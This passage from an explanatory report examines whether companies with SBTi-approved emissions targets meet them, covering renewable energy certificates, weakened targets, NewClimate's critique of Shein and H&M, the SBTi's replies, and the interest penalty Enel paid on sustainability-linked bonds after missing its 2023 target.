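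Jiang and colleagues then tested whether investors reacted to the missed targets by selling shares or trading more. They looked at the three days around each of three events: CDP's release of the 2020 results to investors on 11 October 2021, the publication of the companies' sustainability reports, and any press coverage. They found no significant abnormal return, which is the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain, and no significant rise in trading volume.

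To test for slower reactions, they used a difference-in-differences comparison. For environmental ratings, for example, this takes the change at a company that missed its target after the results came out and subtracts the change at companies that met theirs, which removes any change common to both groups. Companies that missed their targets suffered no significant loss in media sentiment or in their environmental scores from two rating providers, MSCI and Refinitiv. They also did not face significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, though this part of the test covered only the United States.

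The lack of a reaction could have innocent explanations. Investors might have reacted earlier, when the companies first fell behind, or forgiven them because their targets were ambitious or because of the pandemic. Emissions might also matter little in some industries. The researchers tested these explanations, and none accounted for the lack of a reaction. The one exception was that companies that missed unambitious targets did get lower environmental scores from MSCI.

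A null result from 88 companies cannot rule out a small penalty, and the data end in 2021, only months after the results came out, so they would not show a rating agency's reaction if it took a year. But similar tests did detect a reward for setting targets, which suggests that the media and rating agencies responded to the targets and then paid little attention to whether companies met them. After companies announced their 2020 targets, long-term media sentiment rose by 1.3%, Refinitiv's environmental scores by 2.1% and MSCI's by 3.9%, according to the 2023 version. Share prices did not respond significantly to the announcements either, so investors seem to have been indifferent throughout.

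The three failures that made the news may have hurt the companies. From the day before the relevant article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, relative to what the market would predict. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news can move a share price in that time. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports, and journalists appear to have relied on those admissions. If so, companies that openly report missing a target are the most likely to be penalized for it.

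### Progress on SBTi-approved targets

Giesekam and colleagues at the University of Leeds made what they believed was the first public check on approved targets. In 2020 they gathered emissions data from annual reports, company websites and CDP responses for the companies that had won approval by February 2018. They compared each company's emissions with a straight line from the base year to the target year, unless the company had stated a different path.

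Progress could be assessed for 133 targets at 81 companies. The companies had met 21% of the targets, were on track for 44%, and were behind on 35%. Many companies had more than one target, so a larger share of companies, 49%, were behind on at least one, and 23% were behind on all of them. Companies had met or were on track for 75% of the targets that left out scope 3 emissions, which they don't directly control, but only 52% of those that included them.

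Giesekam and colleagues also had to leave out 35 targets because the companies had not published enough information. Of the remaining targets, 65% were achieved or on track. Including the 35 would lower that share to 51% if all of them were behind, or raise it to 72% if none were.

Many of the achieved targets were also undemanding. In 25 of 28 cases, the company had already made more than 40% of the promised cut by the end of the year in which the SBTi approved the target. Fujitsu, for instance, promised to cut part of its scope 3 emissions by 30% between 2013 and 2030. It appears to have reached that level before the SBTi launched, and the SBTi approved the target in August 2017. Some companies may have cut emissions quickly while their applications were under review, or later revised their old figures. Giesekam and colleagues could not tell whether the SBTi had prompted rapid action or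 rewarded past cuts.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Many of the early targets followed a 2°C pathway, and the SBTi has since tightened its criteria, including by checking how fast a company must still cut emissions to meet its target. A company would struggle to get Fujitsu's target approved today. Because the newer targets are harder, a success rate from 2020 may overstate how many companies will meet them.

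Ruiz Manuel and Blok (2023), in *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress*, examined 102 of the largest members of the SBTi and of RE100, a campaign for companies that commit to using only renewable electricity. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' combined scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 35.6%, enough to keep pace with scenarios that limit warming to below 2°C. But a small number of emissions-intensive companies made most of the cuts, so the total is a weak guide to how a typical member performed.

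According to a broader survey by a consultancy, covered by ESG Dive (2025), only 16% of the world's 4,000 largest companies were on track to bring their operations to net zero by 2050. That figure isn't comparable with the 65% above, because a company can be on schedule for a modest 2030 target and still be far from a path to net zero. Many of the 4,000 may also never have promised to reach net zero.

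### Renewable energy certificates

A company that reports falling emissions may have changed very little. Much of the doubt about such reports concerns scope 2, the emissions from purchased energy, because companies can lower that figure by buying renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents a set amount of renewable electricity, and a company can buy it separately from the electricity it uses.

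Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so its scope 2 emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it buys renewable energy certificates for half of that electricity, it can report 20,000 tonnes under the usual market-based method, a cut of 50%, while still drawing the same power from the same grid. The purchase lowered emissions somewhere if the sale of the certificates paid for a new wind farm, but not if they came from an old hydroelectric dam that would have run anyway.

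A 2022 study by Anders Bjørn and three co-authors covered 115 companies from 2015 to 2019, all with SBTi-approved targets, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The companies reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy (scope 2). But Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* reports that two-thirds of that cut came from certificates that probably did not reduce emissions, and that the researchers put the real cut at about 10%. They also estimated that, unless the accounting changed, 42% of the scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real, according to a Bloomberg article republished by the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute as *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*.

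This is a problem for any measure of whether companies meet their targets, because the companies had not necessarily misreported anything. An auditor could confirm that a company had bought the certificates and followed the accounting rules, and the reported emissions cut could still be three times the real one.

The later study *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025) shows how much the rules affect which companies count as on track. It recalculated the scope 2 emissions of 206 companies under three possible restrictions, which covered how close the renewable plant was to the company, how old the plant was, and whether the company had a long-term contract to buy the plant's power. The companies had more than doubled their purchases of certificates between the base year, usually 2019, and 2022.

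Under all three restrictions, the companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions shrank only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. The share changed much more because each company counts as either on track or behind. For example, a company that needs a 20% cut is on track at 21% but behind at 17%. When many companies are barely on track, a small change in the accounting can put a large number of them behind.

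The restrictions are only a rough test of whether a certificate made a difference. A new wind farm nearby might have been built without the company's money, and an old one might have closed without it. A few companies would look better under the restrictions because they had been replacing doubtful certificates with ones that would still count.

The GHG Protocol may soon change its accounting rules. Under its draft update, companies could count only clean power generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the electricity they use, according to Fortune (2026). The current rules require only that the power be generated in the same year and within a much wider area. Fortune reported in August that the draft was unpopular. If the GHG Protocol adopts it, some companies could fall behind on their targets without emitting more, and their progress before and after the change will be hard to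 compare.

### Did the targets cause the cuts?

A company can also meet its target even if the target changed nothing. The invented brewery and cement maker from earlier both promised a 42% cut. The brewery cut 43%, but suppose it would have done so without a target because the national grid switched from coal to wind. Suppose also that the cement maker, which cut only 30%, would have cut 15% without a target. The target would then have doubled the cement maker's cut, even though the company missed it.

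Measuring the effect of a target, or of validation, requires estimating what the company would have done without it. Comparing validated companies with unvalidated ones introduces selection bias, because companies choose whether to apply. A company whose emissions are already falling has more reason to apply, since approval brings good publicity and the target requires little extra effort.

Suppose a power company decides to close a coal plant because the plant is losing money, and then applies for validation. Its emissions fall by 45%. A similar company keeps its plant open, does not apply, and cuts its emissions by 10%. Someone who simply compared the two companies would credit validation with the difference of 35 percentage points, although the first company would have closed its plant anyway.

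Some evidence suggests this happens. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with 2020 targets had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies reporting to CDP. The early targets that companies had mostly met by the time of approval are also evidence of it. But the bias could run in the other direction if companies with rising emissions seek approval to reassure their critics. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance than those that set them early, so results from the first few years may not apply to the thousands of companies that have joined since.

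A better study would match each validated company with an unvalidated one of similar size in the same industry and country, and check that their emissions had followed similar paths for several years before approval. If their emissions then diverged, validation would be a more plausible cause. Researchers still could not account for private plans, such as a plant closure, that would have cut emissions anyway. Studying changes in the SBTi's rules could partly address this problem. For example, the SBTi stopped accepting new targets based on a 2°C pathway in October 2019. Comparing companies approved shortly before and after that date might show whether a tougher target leads to larger cuts, although some companies may have rushed to get approved under the old rules.

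The early studies are decent evidence that many companies with approved targets were cutting their emissions, but weak evidence that approval was the reason. Giesekam and colleagues say they could not determine how far the SBTi had caused the cuts they recorded. Ruiz Manuel and Blok found a 35.6% fall among members, but this does not by itself show what those companies would have done outside the schemes. *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?*, a 2022 review by Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues, found just seventeen studies and described the academic work as only beginning.

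### Targets that weaken before they fall due

Companies can also improve their chances of meeting a target by changing it. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) collects examples of this for Net Zero Tracker, a research group that monitors the climate targets of governments and large companies.

| Company | Change | Where the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Dropped a 45% cut in carbon intensity by 2035 and loosened its 2030 target from 20% to 15–20% | Small print on page 49 of a report |
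| UBS | Moved a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a report |
| HSBC | Replaced a 2030 net-zero target for its operations, travel and supply chain with a 40% cut, and moved net zero to 2050 | Web page |
| Wells Fargo | Dropped its scope 3 targets | Drop-down section of a web page |
| Volvo | Loosened its 2030 target from a 75% cut to 65–75% | Press release |
| Tractor Supply | Dropped all its climate targets | Last item in a list of five announcements |

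Some of these companies disclosed their revisions more openly than others. Shell printed the old targets beside the new ones, so a careful reader could compare them, and Volvo issued a press release, though it called the change an "adjustment". Companies can have good reasons to revise a target, such as a technology that arrives late, but each revision changes what a later success would mean. If Volvo reaches a 68% cut in 2030, it will have met its current target and missed its original one, but anyone who looks only at the targets in force that year will record a success.

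Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (November 2026) includes the group's first systematic analysis of changes to corporate emissions targets, covering the world's 50 largest listed companies. More of these companies had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the negative changes came after the start of 2024, especially at financial institutions and oil and gas companies. They included weaker interim targets, narrower coverage of emissions, and firm commitments reworded as aspirations.

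Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026) quotes Net Zero Tracker's report as finding "little evidence of widespread abandonment" of targets. Of the 4,062 governments and companies that Net Zero Tracker follows, 92% had the same or a similar target status as in 2025, and 64% of the listed companies had a net-zero target. The share of companies with one fell only from 52% to 51% in the United States, despite political hostility to such targets, and rose from 23% to 28% in China.

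Both findings can be true, because a company that halves its 2030 target but still promises net zero by 2050 keeps the same status in the larger count. The 50 largest companies are also a small and unusual group, with many banks and oil producers. In a broader survey by the accounting firm PwC, by contrast, more companies had raised their ambitions (23%) than lowered them (18%), according to OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets*. That survey covered companies that disclose their climate data, which are probably more committed than average.

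The timing of these changes resembles the pattern before 2020, when 85% of the targets that disappeared did so before the target year began. Many of today's targets are due in 2030. If they follow the same pattern, most of those that disappear will be gone before then, and a study that starts with the targets still in force in 2030 will overstate the share of companies that met their targets. Net Zero Tracker plans to launch a tool in early 2027 that should make these changes easier to follow.

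## What do the critics object to, and how does the initiative answer?

Critics say the SBTi approves targets that are too weak, a problem that calls for stricter criteria. They also say companies win praise for announcing targets and then face little scrutiny of whether they meet them, which calls for progress checks. Most of the best-known evidence against the SBTi concerns weak targets, but the End-of-cycle Assessment, one of the main reforms in Version 2, addresses whether companies meet their targets.

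### How the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor works

Much of the evidence comes from the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which the German non-profit research organisation NewClimate Institute produces with another non-profit, Carbon Market Watch. In March, NewClimate Institute (2026) counted four editions since 2022, covering 55 major companies in 15 sectors. It does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

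For the 2023 edition of its report, NewClimate chose the three largest companies by revenue in each of eight sectors, from among those with high-profile climate pledges. The latest edition, *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (Hans, Smit and colleagues, 2025), covers 20 companies in depth and updates the figures for 35 others. These 55 companies reported emissions of about 8 billion tonnes in 2019, equivalent to roughly 15% of the world's total, so their targets matter for the climate. But because the sample isn't random, it can't show how many of the SBTi's roughly 12,000 validated companies have weak targets.

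NewClimate rates how a company discloses its emissions, what targets it sets, how it plans to make the main changes its sector needs (such as switching to electric vehicles), and what it does about the emissions that remain. It scores each on a five-point scale for transparency and for "integrity", meaning quality and credibility. The researchers mainly use what companies publish and do not verify it. A poor rating can therefore mean that a company has a weak strategy or that it has published too little about a good one.

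The Monitor and the SBTi also test targets differently.

| | SBTi, near-term targets under Version 1 | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Company's submission, including confidential data | Public documents |
| Emissions counted | At least 95% of scopes 1 and 2, and usually 67% of scope 3 | Whole value chain |
| Starting point | Company's own base year | 2019, where data allow |
| Benchmark | 1.5°C for scopes 1 and 2, well below 2°C for scope 3 | 1.5°C for the sector, or for the world if no sector benchmark exists |
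| Result | Approved or not | Five-point rating |

Because of these differences, the SBTi and NewClimate can reach opposite conclusions about the same target. Suppose a company emits 10 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 and 90 tonnes in scope 3. It promises to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% and two-thirds of its scope 3 emissions by 25%. If its other emissions stay flat, its total falls by only about 19%. The SBTi could approve this target and label it 1.5°C. NewClimate would compare the 19% with the 43% by which global emissions need to fall between 2019 and 2030, and call the target weak.

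### What the Monitor found

The 2022 edition focused on vague net-zero pledges and found serious credibility problems in most of the strategies it reviewed. Later editions quantified the targets. The table lists the main findings and the complaint each one supports.

| Edition | Finding | Complaint it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The 2030 targets of 22 companies amounted to a median cut of 15% from 2019, or 21% with intensity targets included | Weak targets |
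| 2023 | The net-zero pledges of 24 companies amounted to an average cut of 36% | Weak targets |
| 2023 | 15 of the 24 clearly fell short of 1.5°C milestones for their sector, though most had SBTi approval | Weak targets |
| 2024 | 51 companies had promised an average cut of 30% by 2030 | Weak targets |
| 2025 | The 2030 targets of 16 out of 55 companies were too unclear to convert into a percentage cut | Weak targets |
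| 2025 | None of 20 companies had a strategy of "reasonable" or "high" integrity | Both |
| 2025 | Companies' data were too incomplete to show how far they had cut their emissions | Delivery |

The 2023 figures come from NewClimate Institute's published answers about that edition, and the 2024 figure comes from its *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024). The rise from 15% to 30% partly reflects a larger and different sample, though 19 of the 51 companies had improved their targets in the previous two years. Hans and colleagues could not calculate a comparable figure for 2025 because too many targets had become unclear. Technology companies, for example, relied heavily on renewable energy certificates while their electricity use grew.

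The Monitor provides much less information about delivery. Hans and colleagues gave only two of the 20 companies, H&M Group and lululemon, a "reasonable" rating for disclosure, and said they could not draw meaningful conclusions about emission trends across the group. That is a good reason to want better checks, but not evidence that the companies are failing. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) goes further than the report it announces by describing the companies' emissions as continuing to soar.

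In an October 2025 article, NewClimate Institute complained that the system rewards ambition over action. Its main evidence was the study of targets that ended in 2020, but few of those targets are likely to have had SBTi approval. The article also complained that the system does not separate frontrunners from laggards. Its example, Shein and H&M, is mostly about what the two companies promised, not what they delivered.

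### Shein and H&M

Shein is a Singapore-based online clothing retailer that sells huge numbers of very cheap items. H&M Group is a Swedish fashion retailer. The SBTi lists both companies' 2030 targets as aligned with 1.5°C, and it approved Shein's in May 2025. In the Monitor's fashion chapter, Day, Fraser and colleagues (2025) judged them very differently.

| | H&M Group | Shein |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2019 | 2023 |
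| Target for 2030 | Cut scopes 1, 2 and 3 by 56% | Cut scopes 1 and 2 by 42% and scope 3 by 25% |
| Recent emissions | Falling, roughly on track | More than tripled from 2021 to 2024 |
| SBTi label | 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Monitor's rating of the company's targets | High | Poor |

Day and colleagues calculate that Shein could meet its target in 2030 with emissions 128% above their 2021 level. If Shein emitted 100 units in 2021, it could emit 228 in 2030. This is possible because its emissions had already reached roughly 300 units by 2023, the base year, and the target takes only about a quarter off that. (Day and colleagues put the overall cut at 25% in one place and 22% in another.)

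texfash's *Shein, Boohoo, Others Flunk 2025 Climate Scorecard as Fashion Nears 1.5°C Failure* reports that Shein's scope 3 emissions rose by more than 170% in two years, which is also consistent with the claim that emissions could more than double. If those years were 2021 to 2023, a 25% cut would still leave emissions at slightly more than double the 2021 level.

Shein got this result within the SBTi's rules, which allow any base year from 2015 onwards. A late base year suits a company that has just grown very fast. Shein's published data for 2021 and 2022 are less complete, which is a reasonable argument for using 2023, but a target that starts in 2023 still leaves out the growth before it.

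The 1.5°C label also covers very little of Shein's footprint, because for near-term targets it applies to scopes 1 and 2, and about 95% of Shein's emissions come from its value chain (scope 3). Shein's scope 3 target also leaves out emissions from customers using its products, which made up a fifth of its footprint in 2024. The SBTi allows this because it requires the target to cover only two-thirds of scope 3 emissions.

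Progress checks alone would not reveal any of this. Suppose Shein meets its target exactly, while H&M cuts its emissions by 50% instead of 56%. H&M would have made 89% of its promised cut, so Shein would look like the better performer. Yet Shein's emissions would be more than twice their 2021 level, and H&M's would be half their 2019 level.

Checks would still help establish whether Shein meets even this target. Day and colleagues report that the company claims to have cut its emissions, but that its own figures show otherwise.

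H&M is an imperfect contrast to Shein because the Monitor rates its overall strategy as only "moderate". NewClimate often cites H&M's promise that its suppliers will use 100% renewable electricity by 2030, but electricity supplied only 11% of the known energy use in H&M's supply chain in 2024. Gas and other non-coal fuels supplied at least 59%. The size of H&M's emissions target and the fall in its emissions are better reasons to rank it above Shein.

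Emissions can also rise under an approved target that is measured against profit, as at the sportswear company lululemon. The company promises to cut its scope 3 emissions per unit of gross profit by 60% between 2018 and 2030. It reports a 31% fall in scope 3 intensity, but its absolute scope 3 emissions have risen by 22% since 2021. Lululemon previously measured emissions against revenue. According to Day and colleagues, it switched to profit to meet SBTi requirements, and they think the change made the target even harder to interpret. If progress were checked against the target as worded, higher profits would improve the company's result.

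### How the SBTi defends the targets it approves

In February 2023, the SBTi published a detailed technical response to the Monitor's 2023 edition and attributed most of the disagreement to differences in method (SBTi, 2023). This is partly right, but its explanations are more convincing for some companies than for others.

The SBTi may approve a target that looks vague from outside because companies share commercially sensitive data with it that the public doesn't see. This does not explain Shein's approval, because the features that critics dispute (the base year, the percentages and the missing emissions) are all public. NewClimate also argues that a company that publicly claims climate leadership should publish the information needed to judge the claim. It says it can't determine exactly why its ratings differ from the SBTi's, because the SBTi does not publish enough detail about individual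 approvals.

The SBTi also pointed out that NewClimate was judging old targets by new standards. The best pathways available in 2015 were for 2°C, and the SBTi has required 1.5°C for new targets only since July 2022. Companies have to review their targets every five years, so the old ones remain in place for a while. This is a fair defence of a young scheme whose rules were changing, and it explains part of the gap for carmakers. In June 2025, Hans and colleagues still found approved carmaker targets that relied on methods the SBTi had discontinued. But the defence doesn't apply to Shein's target, which the SBTi approved nearly three years after it tightened the rule.

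SBTi and NewClimate disagree more fundamentally about scope 3. SBTi argued that these emissions are hard to measure and vary greatly, from the production of materials to the use of a finished product, so it accepts several kinds of target. It also doesn't give scope 3 targets a temperature label. NewClimate expects companies that claim to lead on climate to match a 1.5°C path across their whole value chain.

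SBTi is right that NewClimate's approach can be crude. Where no sector benchmark exists, NewClimate may compare a company's scope 3 emissions with the global emissions path. A fast-growing maker of heat pumps could fail that test because it sells more products each year, even if the pumps replace dirtier gas boilers. Shein can't easily use this defence. It sends most parcels straight to customers by air, so its transport emissions are much higher than an average fashion retailer's. That leaves little reason to think its growth has replaced dirtier clothing companies.

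The SBTi's explanation also doesn't justify how it presents the label. NewClimate complained in 2023 that the SBTi's website listed scope 3 targets beside a temperature rating that did not apply to them, so readers were likely to assume it did. It also said companies used SBTi approval in advertising and in court to defend strategies that fall short of 1.5°C. The SBTi could fix much of this without changing any criteria, by writing "1.5°C for scopes 1 and 2 only".

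NewClimate also objects that the SBTi lets food companies offset emissions with carbon that their land absorbs. The SBTi replies that its pathways for farming and forestry already combine emissions and removals, that companies can't buy offsets to meet these targets, and that they can't use the removals to cover emissions from energy and industry. The SBTi is right that this differs from buying credits from someone else's forest, but the combined figure makes it hard to tell how much a company plans to cut its gross emissions. Hans and colleagues cite this problem at Danone and JBS.

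Other raters don't settle the argument. Hans and colleagues compared their ratings with those of several organisations, including the financial data company MSCI. MSCI gave lululemon a temperature score of 1.7°C and H&M 1.9°C, ranking the two companies in the opposite order from NewClimate. NewClimate criticises MSCI for not disclosing enough about its method. Still, the disagreement shows that whether a target is "too weak" depends partly on choices about growth, coverage and how to share out the effort. The problem with Shein's target is unusually clear because simple arithmetic shows it.

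### How the SBTi answers the complaint about delivery

In 2023, the SBTi answered complaints about whether companies meet their targets by pointing to its annual reporting rule, its progress reports and a planned accountability framework. Its main evidence was that companies with approved targets were cutting scope 1 and 2 emissions by an average of 12% a year, faster than the 7.6% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

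This figure would be impressive if it held for whole value chains, but it leaves out scope 3, which the SBTi itself estimates at more than 75% of companies' emissions. For Shein, it would cover only about a twentieth of the footprint. Part of any fall in scope 2 may also come from renewable energy certificates. The figure is a reasonable answer to critics who say no member is cutting emissions, but not to the complaint that outsiders can't tell which members are.

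In a shorter statement on the same day, SBTi (2023) agreed with NewClimate that governments should do more, and argued that voluntary initiatives are critically important until they do. A charity can't fine a company for missing a target, and companies can leave a voluntary scheme if it demands too much.

That explains why the SBTi does not impose legal penalties, but not why it went so long without publishing results for each company. It already names companies for a different failure. Since January 2023, its dashboard has shown "Commitment removed" for a company that promises to set a target and doesn't get one approved within 24 months. Amazon and JBS had both received this label by June 2025. Companies that submitted a target and then missed it got no equivalent label.

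Carbon Market Watch's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) argues that voluntary standards should now put less effort into signing up companies and more into the integrity of those they approve. The SBTi would probably lose some members if it did this. Whether the change is worth it depends on how much the scheme would have reduced those members' emissions, and the evidence on that is weak.

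*Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) describes the new standard as a move from ambition to implementation. The SBTi now accepts that delivery needs more attention, but it also argues that companies should pursue their targets on a best-efforts basis because they don't control every barrier to meeting them.

The barriers argument is irrelevant to whether a target is too weak, and how well it excuses a missed target depends on which emissions caused the miss. Shein can't control how its customers wash their clothes or how quickly China's power grid becomes cleaner. But it chooses to fly individual parcels to customers, and transporting parcels to them produced 33% of its emissions in 2024. Shein couldn't reasonably blame its suppliers or the grid if it missed its target because it kept flying parcels.

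Companies can also reduce some of the barriers they face. Many clothing suppliers lack technical expertise and affordable loans for cleaner equipment. By 2024, H&M had given technical help and favourable financing to 23 supplier projects, including solar panels and replacements for coal boilers. NewClimate argued in 2023 that companies' limited influence over scope 3 emissions is no reason to leave them out of a target, because including them gives companies an incentive to work with suppliers and customers.

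Companies whose targets fall under the old rules, such as Shein, may also get access to the new checks. SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* promised that a Renewal Policy, due in the last quarter of 2026, would explain how all companies in the scheme can use the End-of-cycle Assessment. If the assessment is optional, the companies with the worst results will have the least reason to choose it.

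### What NewClimate thinks of Version 2

NewClimate Institute gave Version 2 a mixed review in its June 2026 briefing. It called the standard a mature framework and welcomed its focus on near-term action. It also found two changes useful: the new order of priorities for climate action, and the rule that companies report cuts in their own emissions separately from support for cuts elsewhere.

According to the briefing, the SBTi is expanding from validating targets to "verifying" progress for the first time. "Verifying" is too strong a word, because companies will assess their own progress.

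Most of NewClimate's criticisms concern the targets themselves. For scope 3 emissions, one company can promise an absolute cut, while a competitor promises to buy from suppliers that have climate targets. NewClimate knows of little evidence that such supplier targets work. Some companies may also be able to leave emissions from the use of their products out of near-term targets entirely. NewClimate sees a high risk that companies as different as Shein and H&M will continue to receive the same approval.

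NewClimate also regrets that the SBTi dropped a plan to make large electricity users match their consumption with clean power hour by hour. The final standard requires them to report how much they match and offers optional recognition to those that match at least 50%. An hourly rule bears on both complaints because it would make targets harder to meet and reported progress more likely to reflect real changes in the power system.

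Some of NewClimate's earlier requests would have increased oversight after approval. NewClimate Institute's *Second input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025) supported spot checks for suspected misconduct and asked the SBTi to renew approvals every two years instead of every five. It also called for approvals under Version 1 to stop as soon as the new standard came out. The SBTi adopted none of these proposals. In June, NewClimate objected again to the overlap between the two versions, but not to the loss of spot checks or to the best-efforts rule.

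In July, Hans (2026) argued in *The new SBTi Net Zero Standard raises the floor* that Version 2 improves the minimum standard but does not identify the companies that go furthest beyond it. He suggested a "gold standard" for leaders, which would help customers distinguish H&M from Shein. But if companies could earn it with targets alone, it would again reward announcements, so it should also require evidence that emissions are falling.

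Frederic Hans has been a member of the SBTi's Expert Working Group on Scope 3 since 2025, as his biography below the article discloses. This gives him useful knowledge of the rules he criticises, but he has also been personally involved in their development. He also co-wrote the June briefing and the 2025 Monitor, so the three publications should not count as three independent opinions.

### Critics outside NewClimate

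The TPI Global Climate Transition Centre at the London School of Economics, which rates whether companies' emissions and targets match climate goals, offers some independent support for both complaints. In the comparison by Hans and colleagues, the SBTi had approved near-term targets for Ford at 1.5°C and well below 2°C, but the centre rated Ford's path for 2027 "not aligned" with any of its benchmarks. Ford's path matched only governments' pledges for 2035, and it aligned with 1.5°C only in 2050. The two organisations use different methods, so the difference does not prove that the SBTi made a mistake, but NewClimate is not alone in finding some approved targets unconvincing in the near term.

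In *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?*, Amin (2026) summarises a report he led for the same centre. He finds that companies are disclosing more climate data than ever, but the gap between what they promise and what they deliver is growing. He criticises large companies in general, not the SBTi in particular.

*Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026) examines how standard-setters govern themselves. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the University of Oxford researchers reviewed the SBTi and four other organisations, including the GHG Protocol. They found clear structures, good separation between fundraising and standard-setting, and a real commitment to consultation. But across the group, outsiders often could not trace how consultation responses had led to final decisions, and the organisations largely lacked formal ways to evaluate how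 well their governing bodies performed.

These are shared findings, so each weakness may not apply equally to the SBTi, which published a long explanation of its choices in Version 2. The researchers recommend that such explanations refer readers more clearly to the responses. Clearer references would be especially useful for the minimum progress criteria, because companies have an obvious interest in a low threshold. The Oxford group and NewClimate are partners in Net Zero Tracker, so the review is not entirely separate from NewClimate's work.

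## How is delivery checked where money or law depends on it?

Somebody outside the company checks the results where a missed target costs money or the law requires verified figures. This applies to sustainability-linked bonds, the EU Emissions Trading System and a new EU consumer law, but only the bonds impose a financial penalty on a company for missing a target it set itself.

| | Sustainability-linked bonds | EU Emissions Trading System | EU Directive 2024/825 |
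|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A verifier hired by the company | An accredited verifier hired by the company, overseen by a public authority | An independent expert |
| What they see | Records behind one or a few indicators | Fuel, production and meter data for each site | The plan behind a public claim |
| How often | Every year | Every year | "Regularly" |
| What failure costs | Higher interest: 0.25 percentage points on Enel's bonds | €100 per missing allowance, adjusted for inflation, plus the allowance itself | Orders and fines under national consumer law |
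| Who sets the limit | The company | EU law, for all sites together | The company |

### How a sustainability-linked bond works

A company that sells a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, but the interest rate it pays investors depends on whether it meets its targets. In June 2021, for example, the Italian electricity company Enel borrowed €1 billion until 2027 at an interest rate of zero. According to WBCSD, a business association, the rate would stay at zero only if Enel's power stations emitted no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023.

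Before selling such bonds, a company can ask an outside firm whether its targets are ambitious. Moody's *Second Party Opinion* (2024) assessed an updated version of Enel's plans. Moody's compared the targets with Enel's past progress, with those of competitors such as Iberdrola and Ørsted, and with the SBTi's 1.5°C pathway. It called them ambitious, citing the SBTi's approval as part of the evidence. Moody's was judging whether the targets were adequate, and it describes the opinion as a point-in-time assessment.

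A verifier then checks the results every year until the bond matures. The accounting firm KPMG checked Enel's 2023 figures. Enel Finance International, the subsidiary that issues most of the bonds, says that if Enel misses a target, the interest rate on the bonds it sold in 2023 rises from the first interest period after the verifier's report comes out. For 2024, Enel published a reasonable assurance report on its emissions per kilowatt-hour, which is a higher level than the limited assurance that Version 2 of the SBTi's standard will require from large companies.

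The verifier's task is fairly easy because the contract depends on only one number, which is calculated from how much fuel Enel's power stations burn and how much electricity they produce. Enel knows both amounts, and the verifier doesn't have to judge whether the company tried hard enough.

### Enel's missed target for 2023

Enel announced the 148-gram target in November 2020. The table's figures come from Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* for 2022 and for 2023 (Enel, 2024), and from Enel Finance International's annual report for 2025.

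| Year | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 214 | |
| 2021 | 225 | |
| 2022 | 229 | |
| 2023 | 160 | 148 |
| 2024 | 101 | 140 |
| 2025 | 97 | 130 |

Enel missed the 2023 target by 12 grams, or 8%. It had delivered 82% of the promised cut measured from 2020, or 94% measured from 2017, when TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* puts the figure at 365 grams. Neither percentage mattered to the bondholders, because the contracts depended only on whether the figure was 148 grams or lower.

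Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To save gas, the Italian government had the national grid operator maximise coal-fired generation until September 2023, and the operator told Enel's coal plants to run as much as possible. In Spain, Enel's subsidiary had asked to close the As Pontes coal plant in June 2021, but the authorities kept it available until the end of 2023. Enel says that without the crisis its result would have been well below 148 grams.

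That may be true, although Enel's emissions per kilowatt-hour had already risen in 2021, before the invasion. Under a best-efforts rule like the SBTi's, an assessor would have to decide how much of the miss to excuse, whereas Enel's bonds paid the higher rate whatever the cause. Such contracts can be less strict. Moody's notes that under Enel's 2024 framework the higher rate may not apply in specific circumstances outside the company's control, and that Enel may recalculate targets after a change in method or a major change to the group.

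Enel missed the target it had chosen, but its emissions were well within what the SBTi's method for the power sector allowed. According to Enel, that method allowed it up to 246 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023, 86 grams more than it emitted. Enel could have let its emissions per kilowatt-hour rise by 15% from their 2020 level and still have been on the SBTi's 1.5°C pathway.

### What the miss cost

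The interest rates on ten Enel bonds depended on the 148-gram target. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that Enel told investors the rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points. The amounts and maturity dates in Enel's list of bonds determine the extra interest cost, assuming the higher rate starts with the first interest period after April 2024.

| | Five euro bonds | Five dollar bonds |
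|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | €5.75 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Extra interest in a full year | €14.4 million | $11.9 million |
| Extra interest until the bonds mature | about €48 million | about $37.5 million |

These add up to about €83 million, the same as TwentyFour Asset Management's estimate. A year earlier, S&P Global (2023) had reported Enel's own calculation of about €80 million.

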